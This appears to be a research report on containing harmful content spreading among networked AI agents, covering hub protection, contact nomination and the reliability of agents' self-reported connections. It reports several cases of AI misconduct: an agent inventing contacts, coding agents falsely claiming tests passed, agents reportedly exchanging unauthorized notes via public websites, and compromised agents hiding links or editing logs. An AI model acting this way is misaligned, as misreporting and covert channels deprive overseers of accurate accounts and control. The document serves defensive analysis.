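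In the example network, an attacker's ability to choose where to start is a reason to protect more hubs than the threshold requires. At p = 0.1, with 30 of the 50 hubs protected, an attacker who starts at one of the other 20 affects about 13 agents on average, compared with about 2 when the harm starts at a random ordinary agent. Once all 50 are protected, the attacker has to start at an agent with 4 contacts and affects about 1.3 agents, including the first. The attacker can still plant the harm in a hundred ordinary agents at once, and protecting hubs does little about that.

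### What it costs to isolate a hub

Hubs usually have many links because other agents need them. In a team arranged around one coordinator, quarantining the coordinator stops the team.

In the example network, quarantining 21 hubs would cut about 27% of all links, while quarantining a random 35% of agents would cut about 58%. The random group would include about 18 hubs, so targeting hubs means quarantining three or four more of them and sparing about 333 ordinary agents. Targeting therefore takes fewer resources unless treating a hub takes nearly 100 times as many as treating an ordinary agent.

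That could happen if one agent approves every payment. Link counts don't measure the value of an agent's work, and an intervention that blocks harm may also block something useful. When Chidichimo applied his method to a game in which players vote out hidden impostors, it lowered repeated votes against innocent players from 89% to 39%, but also lowered correct votes against impostors from 92% to 54%.

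A hub that is cleaned and returned to work unprotected can keep doing its job, but it may be infected again. *Intermittent quarantine suppresses epidemic spreading beyond simple contact reduction* (2026) considers a hub whose contacts link only to it, in a model where recovered members can be reinfected. The hub and its contacts keep reinfecting one another, so the infection's survival time grows exponentially with the number of contacts. The paper examines isolating members part of the time, which would let an agent such as a scheduling assistant work in shifts.

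Alternatively, an operator can leave the hub running and screen what it reads and writes. If screening halves both a hub's chance of catching the harm and its chance of passing it on, the example network needs 27 screened hubs at p = 0.1, compared with 21 fully protected ones. If screening halves only the chance of catching the harm, the number rises to 41. If it lowers that chance by a third, screening all 50 hubs leaves R at 1.09, so the operator still has to quarantine some of them.

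## How can highly connected agents be found without a full map?

An operator without a map can find many of the hubs by asking agents about each other. The operator picks agents at random, asks each to name one of its contacts, and protects that contact instead of the agent it asked. This method is called nomination, and epidemiologists call it acquaintance immunisation. *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations* (Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham, 2003) proposed it for people and computers whose connections nobody has mapped.

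### Why a random contact is often a hub

An agent is nominated when the operator happens to ask one of its contacts and that contact picks it. In the example network of 950 ordinary agents with 4 contacts each and 50 hubs with 40 each, a hub appears on ten times as many contact lists as an ordinary agent, so a nomination, like harm, is ten times as likely to reach it. If agents link at random, an agent's chance of receiving a given nomination is its number of contacts divided by the network's 5,800 link ends. That is 0.69% for each hub, so a nomination finds one of the 50 hubs 34.5% of the time, compared with 5% for a random pick.

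The same effect explains the friendship paradox, a term sociologists use for the fact that most people's friends have more friends than they do. *Friendship paradoxes in networks* (Lee and Jo, 2026) shows that the agent at the end of a random link has, on average, as many contacts as the average across all agents plus the variance divided by that average. In the example network, this is 5.8 + 61.6 ÷ 5.8, or 16.4. If every agent has the same number of contacts, the variance is zero and nomination has no advantage.

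Lee and Jo also describe a real-world test during a 2009 flu outbreak at Harvard. Researchers compared 319 students with 425 others whom those students had named as friends. The flu curve of the named friends ran 13.9 days ahead of the first group's, as one would expect if the friends had more contacts.

### How many nominations the example network needs

After M nominations, the chance that an agent with k contacts is still unprotected is approximately

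exp(−k × M ÷ 5,800)

After 73 nominations, the chance that an agent has not yet been named is 60% for a hub and 95% for an ordinary agent. The operator has protected about 20 hubs and 46 ordinary agents. These add up to 66 rather than 73 because some nominations repeat a name. In the formula for R as a sum over agents, the remaining hubs contribute about 47,100 and the remaining ordinary agents about 10,800. The total is just under 58,000, the level at which R is 1 when p = 0.1.

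| p | Agents to protect at random | Agents to protect by nomination | Hubs to protect with a full map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 35% | 7% | 2.1% |
| 0.2 | 68% | 16% | 3.9% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 31% | 5% |

The advantage over random choice shrinks as p rises, because later nominations mostly go to ordinary agents or to hubs the operator has already protected.

Cohen and colleagues' formula gives slightly higher numbers at p = 0.1, with 76 nominations and 69 protected agents. It accounts for a hub rarely naming any particular contact, since it chooses among 40. Agents that nobody has named are therefore more likely to have hubs as contacts, and harm spreading among them reaches hubs a little more often.

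These numbers are averages, so an operator should ask more agents than the threshold requires. If 73 nominations identified 17 hubs instead of 20, R would be about 1.07. With 100 nominations, the operator would protect about 88 agents and R would average 0.86.

Cohen and colleagues calculated the critical fraction, which is the share of a population that must be protected to contain harm that always crosses a link. In networks where the largest hubs grow with the population, this fraction is close to 100% for random protection and about 25% for nomination. Their simulations of a million members agreed with these calculations.

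### Asking better questions

Asking an agent usually takes fewer resources than protecting one, so an operator can ask more agents and protect fewer. Cohen and colleagues suggest protecting only agents that several others have named. In the example network, asking 200 agents and protecting those named at least twice would bring R to about 1 with 28 protected agents, 20 of them hubs. That is close to the 21 agents an operator with a full map would protect.

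An agent that knows how busy its contacts are can also name the busiest one. An ordinary agent in the example network has an 82% chance of having at least one hub among its 4 contacts. About 31 such nominations would be enough and would protect about 25 agents. In *Improving immunization strategies*, Gallos, Liljeros and colleagues (2007) report a method that uses only local information and works almost as well as using a full map to protect the best-connected members. They compared it with other methods on three real social networks and a model network.

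Picking agents at random requires a list of agents, which nobody has for the open internet. An operator can avoid this by asking any agent to name a contact, asking that contact to name another, and so on. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* explains that this random walk visits agents in proportion to their number of contacts, so protecting those it visits works as well as nomination. The walk can't reach agents with no links to the part of the network where it started.

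After an outbreak begins, the operator can ask affected agents where the harm came from. An agent's chance of being the source is proportional to k × (k − 1), its contribution to the formula for R, so in the example network the source would be a hub 87% of the time. Lee and Jo describe a simulation on real contact data from 567 people in Copenhagen in which tracing sources cut the epidemic's peak by about 50%, compared with about 15% for the control group. Tracing sources among agents requires logs that show which message or file carried the harm.

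### One contact of a random agent, or a random link

*Interventions with Inversity in Unknown Networks Can Help Regulate Contagion* (Kumar, Krackhardt and Feld, 2021) compares two ways of using contact lists. In the "local" strategy, which is nomination as described above, each agent asked supplies one name. In the "global" strategy, the operator selects each contact on an agent's list with a fixed probability. An agent with 40 contacts then supplies, on average, ten times as many names as an agent with 4, which amounts to sampling links at random.

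Changing which agents are linked doesn't affect how often the global strategy finds hubs, as long as each agent keeps the same number of contacts. But it does affect how well the local strategy works, as the example network shows.

| Whom the hubs link to | Nominations that land on a hub | Sampled links that lead to a hub |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, at random | 34.5% | 34.5% |
| Only ordinary agents | 50% | 34.5% |
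| Only one another | 5% | 34.5% |

An operator can use a number called inversity to choose between nomination and sampling links. Inversity is the correlation, across every link counted in both directions, between the number of contacts the agent at one end has and 1 divided by the number the agent at the other end has. It is positive when hubs tend to link to poorly connected agents, in which case nomination works better, and negative when hubs tend to link to hubs, in which case sampling links works better. An operator can estimate inversity from a sample of links by counting the contacts of the agents at both ends of each link.

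If hubs link only to one another, nomination does no better than random choice. Sampling links still works on average, but hubs appear only on the lists of other hubs, which make up just 5% of the agents asked. An operator who asked 20 agents would have about a 36% chance of asking no hub and so finding none.

Kumar and colleagues tested both strategies on the social networks of 75 villages in southern India. When they treated each household as one member of the network, inversity was mostly positive and nomination did better, but when they treated each person as a member, inversity was mostly negative and sampling links did better. For AI agents, the better strategy might likewise depend on whether the network's members are single agents or the firms that run them.

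In the household networks, random protection had to cover about 50% of households to reach a given level of resistance to outbreaks, compared with about 25% for either strategy. The gains were small in networks where members had similar numbers of contacts, such as the Californian road network.

### Comparing a few agents at a time

Liu, Sanhedrai and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient network immunization under limited knowledge*, study a defender who can see only n random members of a network at a time. The defender protects the one with the most contacts, then repeats this with a new group. This is the same as random protection when n = 1, and the same as using a full map to protect the most connected members first when n covers the whole network.

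On random networks with a million members and an average of four contacts each, groups of about ten worked nearly as well as full knowledge of the network. Networks dominated by very large hubs needed larger groups, with group size growing roughly with the logarithm of the network's size, which is about 14 for a million members.

With groups of ten, the operator of the example network would have to protect about 59 agents at p = 0.1, slightly fewer than with nomination. But choosing them would mean looking up about 590 contact counts, and counting the contacts of all 1,000 agents would hardly take longer. The method helps when many defenders each see a small part of the network, but it doesn't reduce the total amount of looking. Liu and colleagues describe this case in terms of teams of vaccinators.

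That resembles a network in which many firms run agents. Suppose 100 operators each run ten of the example network's agents, with the hubs distributed at random. If each operator protected only its best-connected agent, they would protect about 40 hubs and 60 ordinary agents, and R would fall from 1.54 to about 0.45. Operators would not have to share any information about their connections with each other. However, if five operators ran all 50 hubs, the same rule would protect only five hubs, and R would still be about 1.39.

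### Knowing only how many agents have many contacts

If agents link at random, knowing how many agents have each number of contacts is enough to calculate how many highly connected agents an operator has to protect, but not to identify them. An operator could publish a rule such as "protect any agent with more than 20 contacts", but this works only if each agent's operator counts correctly and complies.

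*Optimal Interventions on the Linear Threshold Model in Large-Scale Networks* (Cianfanelli, Messina and colleagues, 2026) designs interventions without a full map of the network. In its model, each member adopts a behaviour once a certain number of its contacts have, and a planner can pay to lower that number, called the threshold. The planner sorts members into types by their incoming links, outgoing links, threshold and cost, then calculates what share of each type to treat, and by how much, so that most of the population adopts the behaviour at the lowest cost. The calculation doesn't become harder as the network grows.

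The guarantee covers large networks wired at random, where almost any choice of members within a type will work. For a particular real network, Cianfanelli and colleagues offer only simulations, which suggest the approach is useful. Their planner is also trying to spread a behaviour, whereas someone containing harm would want to raise thresholds. The method might be more directly useful for spreading a protective habit, such as warning other agents about suspicious messages.

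An operator can estimate the distribution of contacts from nominations. Agents are named in proportion to their number of contacts, k, so dividing each agent's count by k corrects the bias. In the example network, 34.5% of named agents are hubs, with 40 contacts each, and 65.5% are ordinary agents, with 4 each. Dividing each share by the number of contacts gives 0.0086 and 0.164, and the first is 5% of their total, which is the true share of hubs. Lee and Jo report that, in networks of up to 42 million members, sampling 1,000 members through links reproduced the best-connected end of the distribution much better than picking 1,000 at random. The operator still has to learn how many contacts each named agent has.

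### Where nomination fails

Nomination works only if some members have more contacts than others, but modest differences are enough. In Cohen and colleagues' calculations, nomination lowered the critical fraction considerably even in a network where members had about three contacts each and there was no separate group of hubs.

This method also needs agents that can list their contacts. An agent with a message log can do this, as one did for Microsoft's testers. An agent that writes to a shared folder without knowing who reads it can still name the folder, and the operator can then screen the folder as it would a highly connected agent. In the 30-agent runs in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a few shared files and a few agents accounted for most of the spread.

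The contact an agent names also has to be chosen at random from its list. An agent asked for one contact may well name the one it deals with most. Lee and Jo cite a study of about 90,000 mobile phone users in which people's most frequent contacts had, on average, fewer contacts than they did. Naming those contacts would lead away from hubs. But a frequent contact is more likely to catch or pass on harm, and *Epidemic processes in complex networks* cites work in which choosing the contacts with the strongest links worked better than ordinary nomination. If the aim is to find hubs, ordinary software should draw the name at random from the agent's log.

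One-way links are a more serious problem because which agents are found depends on how the question is worded. If an operator asks agents whose output they read, agents are named in proportion to how many readers they have. Lee and Jo's formula for one-way networks shows that the named agents will also read more agents than average only if the number of readers an agent has is correlated with the number of agents it reads. An agent that sends a newsletter to 500 others but reads nothing from other agents would be named quickly. It can't relay harm from other agents, though, so protecting it helps only if an attacker might start there.

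In some human networks the two numbers are correlated. Lee and Jo describe data on 28.5 million Twitter users in which random users had 42 followers on average. The accounts they followed averaged about 1,600 followers, and the accounts that followed them averaged about 1,400, so asking either question would have found well-connected users. But academics invited to sit on thesis committees had usually issued fewer invitations than the people who invited them, so asking for the name of someone invited wouldn't find the most frequent inviters.

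On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, the wording of the question could matter a lot. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) links each agent to the agents it replied to. Only about 20% of the links ran both ways, compared with 30–70% in some human networks. Agents replied to 11.7 others on average, but the median was 1, because a few agents wrote a very large share of the replies. These "super-repliers" respond to many agents, so they could relay harm widely. An operator would find them by asking agents "Who has replied to you?" Asking "Whom have you replied to?" would instead find the agents that attract the most replies.

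The other evidence from Moltbook is mixed. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that 10% of the agents received nearly half of all interactions, and that well-connected agents dealt mostly with less connected ones. Nomination tends to beat sampling links in networks with this pattern. But *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), which examined the site's interactions day by day until 8 February 2026, found no agents that remained dominant. An agent that was a hub last month may no longer be one, so an operator would have to repeat the nominations and ask only about recent contacts.

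### Tests on people, and none yet on AI agents

In simulations on human contact data, nomination generally works better than random choice, but the margin varies widely. Lee and Jo based a simulation on a French survey of 2,029 people and had health workers vaccinate ten people a day. At the peak, 437 people were infected without vaccination, 174 with random vaccination, 62 with nomination and 16 when the best-connected people were vaccinated first. The simulated networks had the survey's numbers of contacts but almost no loops. In simulations on complete maps of 75 Indian villages, random vaccination reduced total infections by 32.3% and nomination reduced them by a further 10.7%. Vaccinating the best-connected 10% led to about two-thirds fewer infections than random vaccination.

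Field trials have tested whether nomination helps good practices spread. In Mumbai, researchers promoted iron-fortified salt to a fifth of the women in each of 50 buildings. When they chose friends of random women, or random women together with a friend, 21–22% of women bought the salt, compared with 13% when they chose random women and 7% with no promotion. Airoldi and Christakis (2024) tried friendship nomination for health advice in 176 Honduran villages, and it was more efficient than random choice for 34 of 117 outcomes. A simulation of drinking among 4,819 American students found no significant gain from having randomly chosen students bring friends to a prevention programme, although targeting the best-connected students did help. Hsiao and Christakis (2026) warn that programmes aimed at well-connected people can fail when those people are clustered together.

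As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of nomination on AI agents. The closest studies, such as the tests on star networks by Abedini and colleagues, show only that there may be hubs worth finding. A first test could use the Moltbook data, in which researchers can already count each agent's replies. They could simulate nominations with each wording of the question, remove the agents named, and compare the fall in R with the fall from removing the same number of agents at random. A test with live agents would also have to check whether the agents they name match their logs.

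## How accurate are agents' own reports of their connections?

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of how accurately language-model agents can list their own contacts. Nomination depends on such lists, and ranking agents by number of contacts requires someone to supply the counts. The existing evidence covers related questions, such as what registries record, how well agents describe their own work, and how well people remember whom they talked to.

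### Where a map could come from

| Source | Who supplies the information | What it shows about links |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cards and most registries | The operator | How to reach an agent and what it can do |
| Operator's declaration | The operator | Links that the operator set up or knows about |
| Agent's answer | The agent | Links in its memory, notes or message log |
| Registry of handshakes | The network that connects the agents | Pairs of agents that have agreed to communicate |
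| Platform log | The platform | Messages and tool calls that pass through the platform |
| Network metadata | Hosting companies and relays | Which addresses exchange traffic, when and how much |

The top three rows are self-reported, and the others are observed.

Agent cards are the easiest reports to obtain, because operators publish them. Under Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for messages between agents from different companies, the card is a file that the operator puts at a standard web address. It lists the agent's skills, its address and how to log in. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares these cards with four other ways of listing agents. As described there, none of the five records which other agents an agent exchanges messages with.

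The AGNTCY directory comes closest to recording agents' connections. Its records can include the models, tools and data sources that an agent needs. Two agents' records could show that both read the same database, but not that one of them also writes to it. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID automatically lists agents built in two of Microsoft's own products, so nobody has to remember to register them, but it doesn't record their contacts.

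*Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) proposes NANDA, an index that agents would use to find each other. Each record takes up at most 120 bytes and holds an identifier and pointers to a fuller description. Two agents need the index only until they have connected, and then they communicate directly until the session expires. The index's operator could therefore log that one agent looked up another, but not how many messages they exchanged.

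Raskar and colleagues treat the claims agents advertise about themselves as unverifiable, and want a trusted third party to sign each one. A signature shows who vouches for a claim, but if the claim were a list of contacts, it could not show that the list was complete unless the signer had another way to find missing contacts.

Operators can also declare links directly, as they do in the configuration files that Narayanan and Nagaraj's circuit breaker uses to build its map. Many firms may not be able to do this yet. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten practitioners who govern AI in large companies. Some companies had created thousands of agents with tools that need little programming, without controls to match. The practitioners first wanted an inventory of agents, then cards naming the tools and other entities each agent interacts with, and graphs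 of which agents depend on which. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells governance software, so they have an interest in the demand they describe. Still, a firm that can't list its agents can't list their links either, so its map will be missing whole agents.

### What logs and network providers can record

A platform that carries every message can record the sender and receiver of each one, but not every logging system does so. According to the survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), some systems record the sending and receiving agents and where the content came from. Others record prompts and model outputs, or the inputs and results of each function the agent calls. These logs may contain everything an agent read without identifying which agent wrote it.

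A log that meets the minimum requirements of the EU's AI Act could still omit the links along which harm spreads. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a report of an attack on an agent should contain. It notes that the Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months but does not prescribe fields for tool calls, changes to memory or the delegation of tasks. The Act's rules for high-risk systems won't apply before December 2027.

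Companies that carry internet traffic have different information about agents' connections. Encryption hides what a message contains, but the network still needs an address to deliver it. According to *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity* (Dangol, 2026), a relay learns the sender, receiver, timing and size of each message it forwards, a registry learns who looked up whom, and an agent, or anyone holding its logs, learns only about the agent's own exchanges.

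Dangol then measured how concentrated this view is for servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. Through the public MCP registry, Dangol found 1,424 distinct addresses that an agent could reach remotely. Cloudflare was in front of 42% of them. Cloudflare, Amazon and Google together accounted for 75%, and the ten largest providers for 92%.

These percentages are shares of servers, and the shares of traffic could be quite different if a few servers are much busier than the rest. A provider can record connections to the servers it fronts, but not those between agents and servers elsewhere. Most of the servers offer tools, so the provider would mainly record links between agents and tools. If two agents use the same server, one may be leaving text there for the other to read, or they may never touch the same data. The registry lists only public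 servers, so the count omits those that companies run internally. Together, three large providers could supply a useful part of a map, particularly the busiest shared servers, but not all of it.

### A registry that does record links

*Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks* (Calin, 2026) analyses one of the few networks with a central record of which agents may talk to each other. Agents on the Pilot Protocol, most of them running OpenClaw, are unreachable by default. Two agents can communicate only after a cryptographic handshake, which passes through a registry that stores the result as a trust link. Calin took a snapshot of all 626 agents on 11 February 2026 and could see their links but not their messages, which were encrypted.

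The registry held 1,971 trust links. In 401 cases, an agent had completed the handshake with itself, so 64.1% of the agents appeared among their own contacts. Calin doesn't know why, but the agents may have been testing the handshake, or a set-up script may have run through a list of addresses that included the agent's own.

Agents have an average of 6.29 contacts with these self-links counted and 5.01 without them. The size of the difference implies that the higher average counts each self-link as two contacts. The registry showed only nine agents with no links, but another 57 were linked only to themselves, so 66 agents were isolated.

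The self-links are errors in the observed map, not in the agents' own reports, so even an observed map needs cleaning before anyone calculates with it. Two extra contacts make little difference to the best-connected agent, which had 39, but they triple the count of an agent with one. The self-links therefore distort the average far more than the ranking of hubs. They could also waste nominations, because an agent that appears on its own list may name itself.

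Two agents with a trust link may never have used it, and Calin's data can't distinguish active links from unused ones. The registry also doesn't record what OpenClaw agents exchange through messaging apps or shared files. As a list of links that could carry harm, it therefore includes too many trust links and omits other channels.

In the registry, agents themselves report only a set of tags describing their abilities, such as "writing" or "scheduling". The network doesn't check these tags, and 42% of agents declared none, including the agent with 39 links. Anyone using only the tags to look for hubs would have had no reason to notice that agent.

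Calin, who works for the company that runs the network, calls the resulting structure a society of machines that nobody designed. The snapshot isn't enough to establish that nobody designed it, because people set up some of the agents by hand and there is no way to tell which ones from the data.

### How well agents describe what they have done

An agent asked about its contacts can answer from the text currently in front of the model, from notes it made in earlier sessions, or by searching a message log. If it can search a log, its answer can be nearly as good as the log. If it has only notes, it will miss every contact it didn't write down. If it has neither, it may still produce a plausible list, as o3 did when it invented 93 contacts in the AI Village. One agent on Microsoft's platform named five of its real message partners when testers asked, but a single case can't show how often agents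 leave contacts out.

The closest large measurement covers agents' reports of their own actions, not their connections. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) uses recordings of real programmers working with coding agents. When an agent finishes, it writes a summary for the programmer, and the software separately logs every action it took. In 5,115 sessions with both records, the summary mentioned 9.4% of the logged actions on average. A language model that tried to reconstruct the types of action from the summary alone scored 0.20 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

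Most of that gap arises because the summaries are much shorter than the sessions. The median session had 59 actions and the median summary made four claims, and no programmer would want all 59 actions listed. Since nobody had asked the agents for a complete account, the 9.4% figure is weak evidence of how many contacts an agent could list on request. It does suggest that operators shouldn't try to map agents' connections from the summaries agents already write.

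Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that agents' summaries matched what they did when they had followed their stated plan. The further agents had departed from the plan, the more their summaries resembled the plan instead of the log. The researchers can't say why, and they measured this on a coarse scale of six types of action. If agents describe their contacts in the same way, an agent might name the colleagues listed in its instructions and leave out the ones it approached when the plan failed, which are the ones its operator knows least about.

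Some of the summaries' claims were also false or impossible to confirm. One agent reported that all tests had passed when it had run none, and another reported creating a request to merge code that appeared nowhere in its log. Of 99 claims checked by hand, the log supported 36. The sample came from claims that simple matching rules had failed to place, so 36% isn't an estimate of how many claims are supported overall. A language model checking the same 99 claims accepted 67% of them, which is a reason not to let one model judge another's list of contacts without looking at the log.

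Newer models don't seem to know their own habits accurately either. *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how they typically behave in everyday tasks, and compared their answers with what they did when given the tasks. Each model answered every question ten times, with the options reshuffled. The answers only partly matched the models' behaviour and didn't reliably identify a model's most common behaviour. Habits are harder to report than contacts, though, because an agent can look up a contact in a log but has to generalise about a habit.

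Researchers could test this directly, with little extra work, on a platform that already logs messages. They could ask each agent to list everyone it had exchanged content with in the past week, then calculate what share of its real contacts it listed and what share of the listed contacts were real. They should report both figures separately for hubs. Suppose agents in the example network reported accurately but never listed more than ten names. The ordinary agents, 95% of the network, have only 4 contacts each, so their reports would be perfect, and all reports together would cover 74% of link ends. Yet every hub would appear to have 10 contacts instead of 40.

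### Kinds of error

If a link is missing from an agent's report, asking again helps only if the agent forgot the link, not if nobody could have known about it.

| Error | Could the agent report correctly? | Could its operator? | Would a message log help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten link | If it can search a log | Sometimes | Yes |
| Outdated report | If asked again | If asked again | Yes, if recent |
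| Link created at run time | While it remembers | Often not | If it records delegation |
| Onward link inside another firm | Rarely | Rarely | Only the other firm's log |
| Shared file or forum | It can name the place but rarely the readers | If it controls access | If it records who reads and writes |
| Deliberately hidden link | Yes, but it doesn't | Yes, but it doesn't | Unless someone alters it |
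| Invented link | If it can search a log | Usually | Yes |

Agents' reports can go out of date quickly, as the changing hubs on Moltbook suggest. Addresses in registries can go out of date too. The NANDA proposal lets some addresses expire after 30 to 60 seconds, but A2A cards have no expiry date. The registries that Singh and colleagues compared don't record contacts, so they have no rule for how long a contact list stays valid.

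Some links form only at run time, because an agent that coordinates others often decides which ones to call after it has started a task. Pustozerova and colleagues add that agents can generate temporary agents, which may no longer exist by the time anyone asks about connections. They also distinguish the tools an agent is allowed to use from the ones it did use, and compare this to Android apps that request more permissions than they need. A declaration written in advance can therefore include links that are never used and omit links the agent creates during a task.

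Some connections can't be reported because the operator doesn't know about them. A practitioner told Elsayed and Jones that a company's agent may deal with another firm's agent, which may have access to a "fifth party or fourth party without authorization". The company might truthfully report one outside contact without knowing how far its messages travel.

An operator can't report a link that it doesn't know its agents have made. For example, in September 2026, Reuters' *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* described researchers' findings that agents had exchanged notes through a public wiki and more than ten other websites.

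Hidden links are the hardest to study because the agent that knows the most about them is the one hiding them. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromised agent may also alter its logs, or that an attacker who knows what a report must contain may design an attack that leaves no trace in it. A log that the agent can edit is therefore hardly more reliable than the agent's own report.

Reports that omit links evenly across the network do different damage from reports that omit the same number of links at the hubs. Invented links can send protection to the wrong agents.

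### What happens when people report their contacts

Bernard, Killworth and Sailer asked people whom they had communicated with and compared the answers with observations or records of their communication. The groups they studied included amateur radio operators, the staff of an office and users of an early computer conferencing system. Their review with Kronenfeld, *The Problem of Informant Accuracy* (1984), concluded that about half of what people report is probably incorrect in some way.

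*Contact Patterns in a High School* (Mastrandrea, Fournet and Barrat, 2015) compared several ways of measuring contact among students at a French school. Wearable sensors recorded when two students were face to face at close range. Students were also asked to keep diaries of their contacts and to name their friends in a survey. The diaries missed most short contacts but included most long ones, and students tended to overestimate how long their contacts had lasted. Many students never filled in a diary. Even so, both the diaries and the friendship survey correctly showed how much different classes mixed.

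Leaving out short contacts does less harm when tracing diseases than it would with agents. Infection generally becomes more likely the longer two people spend together, so the contacts that students forgot were mostly the less risky ones. A prompt worm can spread between agents in a single short conversation, as it often did in the *AgentWorm* tests. An agent that notes only its regular partners could therefore leave out a brief exchange that infected it.

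The finding about classes is more encouraging. If agents' incomplete reports also preserve the broad pattern, they could show which teams or firms exchange the most content, and so where a bridge between groups is likely to be. That would help in choosing which groups to separate, but not in finding a particular hub.

Agents' reports could also be much better than people's. People can't consult a transcript of last week's conversations, and they get tired of keeping diaries, whereas software can easily query an agent's log every day. But if the software reads the log directly, the result is observed connectivity, and the agent's own account is no longer needed. Elsayed and Jones similarly recommend generating agent cards automatically from the platforms on which the agents run.

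A population of agents could also report its connections less completely than a population of people. Different people forget different things, so asking more of them fills some of the gaps. Agents that run the same model with the same instructions may all leave out the same kind of link, such as shared folders, in which case asking a thousand of them would reveal little more than asking ten. Nobody has tested whether this happens when agents report their contacts.

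### What a published map gives away

An accurate map of agents' connections helps attackers as well as defenders because it shows which agents are hubs. Harm that starts at a hub is far more likely to cause a large outbreak, and a public list of hubs would save an attacker the work of finding them.

A map also exposes business relationships. Singh and colleagues say that even searching for agents shouldn't reveal relationships between organisations, particularly in clinical research. In Dangol's example, an agent contacts a sanctions-screening agent, then a payment-settlement agent, then a contract-review agent. An observer could guess that a cross-border deal was under way without reading any messages.

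Dangol tested how much an observer could do with such information. A classifier given only the pattern of traffic between real agents identified the type of task six times as often as chance. In a live test environment, an attacker that recognised a task from its opening steps took a competing action first in nearly every contested round. The classifier failed on sequences of steps absent from its training data. Dangol also found that ordinary traffic between the parts of a software service reveals at least as much. The danger with agents is that their traffic crosses company boundaries and they act on the result without waiting for a person.

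These attacks used live traffic, and a monthly list of contacts would reveal much less. But Dangol's remedy is to design networks in which no single party can observe who contacts whom. Adopting it would also remove one of the few sources of connection data that doesn't depend on anyone's honesty, so containment would rely more on what agents and operators chose to declare.

Operators may withhold that information for similar reasons. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that an attacker could cause an incident at a rival to force it to file a report containing confidential details. They suggest replacing free text with standard categories broad enough that several reports fall into each. With a category such as "more than 20 contacts", a coordinator could see which agents to protect without learning who those agents deal with. Anyone who obtained the list could still identify the hubs, and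 in a small industry with one large scheduling agent, everybody would know whose it was.

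## How much protection is lost when the reports are wrong?

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test in which someone protected or quarantined AI agents based on the connections those agents reported. Published defences generally start with a correct map of the agents' connections. Examples are INFA-Guard, by Zhou and colleagues, and *SAIGuard* (2026), which removes harmful agents together with their links. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of multi-agent systems, lists complete logs and stable links among the conditions a defence may have to assume. It warns that a defence can't reliably detect a failure caused by an interaction it can't observe.

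The closest formal work is *Network Intervention by Polling Strategic Agents* (2026), which studies players in an economic game. A planner who knows nothing about the network relies on the players to report how many contacts they have. The less the planner knows, the more it depends on accurate reports. The planner follows random chains of contacts and multiplies the reported counts along each chain, so errors compound. If every player reported half their contacts, an estimate over three steps would be an eighth of its true value.

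That paper is about prices, not outbreaks, so the loss of protection has to be estimated from the formula for R and studies of human contacts.

### Errors that leave the hubs on top

In the example network, each of the 50 hubs has 40 contacts and contributes 130 times as much to R as an ordinary agent with 4. An operator with a limited budget therefore needs the reports to rank the hubs first, and the exact counts matter much less.

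The table assumes that p is 0.2 and that the operator protects the 50 agents reporting the most contacts, choosing at random between ties.

| Error in the reports | Share of contacts missing | R calculated from the reports, before protection | True R after protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3.08 | 0.39 |
| Every agent reports half its contacts | 50% | 1.44 | 0.39 |
| No agent lists more than ten contacts | 26% | 0.74 | 0.39 |
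| Each contact has a 90% chance of being left out | 90% | 0.31 | 0.93 |
| 12 hubs report 4 contacts each | 7% | 2.64 | 1.03 |

If every agent reports half its contacts, the operator protects the same agents as with perfect reports. Even if a random 90% of contacts are missing, about 40 of the 50 agents with the most reported contacts are still hubs, and an outbreak dies out. But if 12 hubs pose as ordinary agents, an outbreak can grow even though the reports omit only 7% of contacts.

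Errors that preserve the ranking still distort the operator's estimate of the danger. If no agent lists more than ten contacts, the reports give an R of 0.74, and the operator might conclude that the network needs no protection. If every agent reports half its contacts, the operator would calculate that protecting 17 hubs is enough. The true number is 39, and with only 17 protected, R would be about 2.2. An operator who suspects that reports are incomplete should use them to decide which agents to protect first, but use another source, such as a sample of message logs, to estimate how many to protect.

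A fixed cut-off is more fragile than a ranking. Under a rule such as "protect any agent with more than 20 contacts", nobody would be protected if every agent reported only half its contacts, because each hub would report exactly 20.

### Hubs that pass as ordinary agents

Suppose the operator protects every agent that reports 40 contacts, and some hubs report only 4. Each hub that underreports adds 0.027 to R at p = 0.1 and 0.054 at p = 0.2.

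| p | Hubs that must be protected | Hubs that can hide before an outbreak can grow |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21 | 29 |
| 0.2 | 39 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0 |

At p = 0.1, more than half the hubs can lie about their connections and the protection still barely holds. The margin disappears as the harm becomes more infectious, so an operator who doesn't know p to within a factor of two can't tell whether the network tolerates 29 hidden hubs or 11.

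If 30 hubs hide, the operator has protection left over for 30 more agents. Giving it to randomly chosen agents would cover about one hidden hub, which would raise the number of liars the network tolerates at p = 0.1 from 29 to 31.

The operator also gets no warning. With 30 hubs hidden and the other 20 protected, the R calculated from the reports is 0.25, while the true value is just over 1.

A hub missing from the top of the list has the same effect on R whether it lied, forgot most of its contacts, or its firm left it off the inventory.

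A few missing links can do similar damage when one agent connects two groups. In the earlier example of a firm with ten sales agents, eight finance agents and one go-between, the network has 79 links. If the reports omit the go-between's three links to finance, 4% of the total, the map shows two separate teams. The go-between drops from first to last in the ranking by paths, so the operator sees no reason to protect it, even though it is the only agent through which harm can spread between the teams.

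### Ordinary agents that pose as hubs

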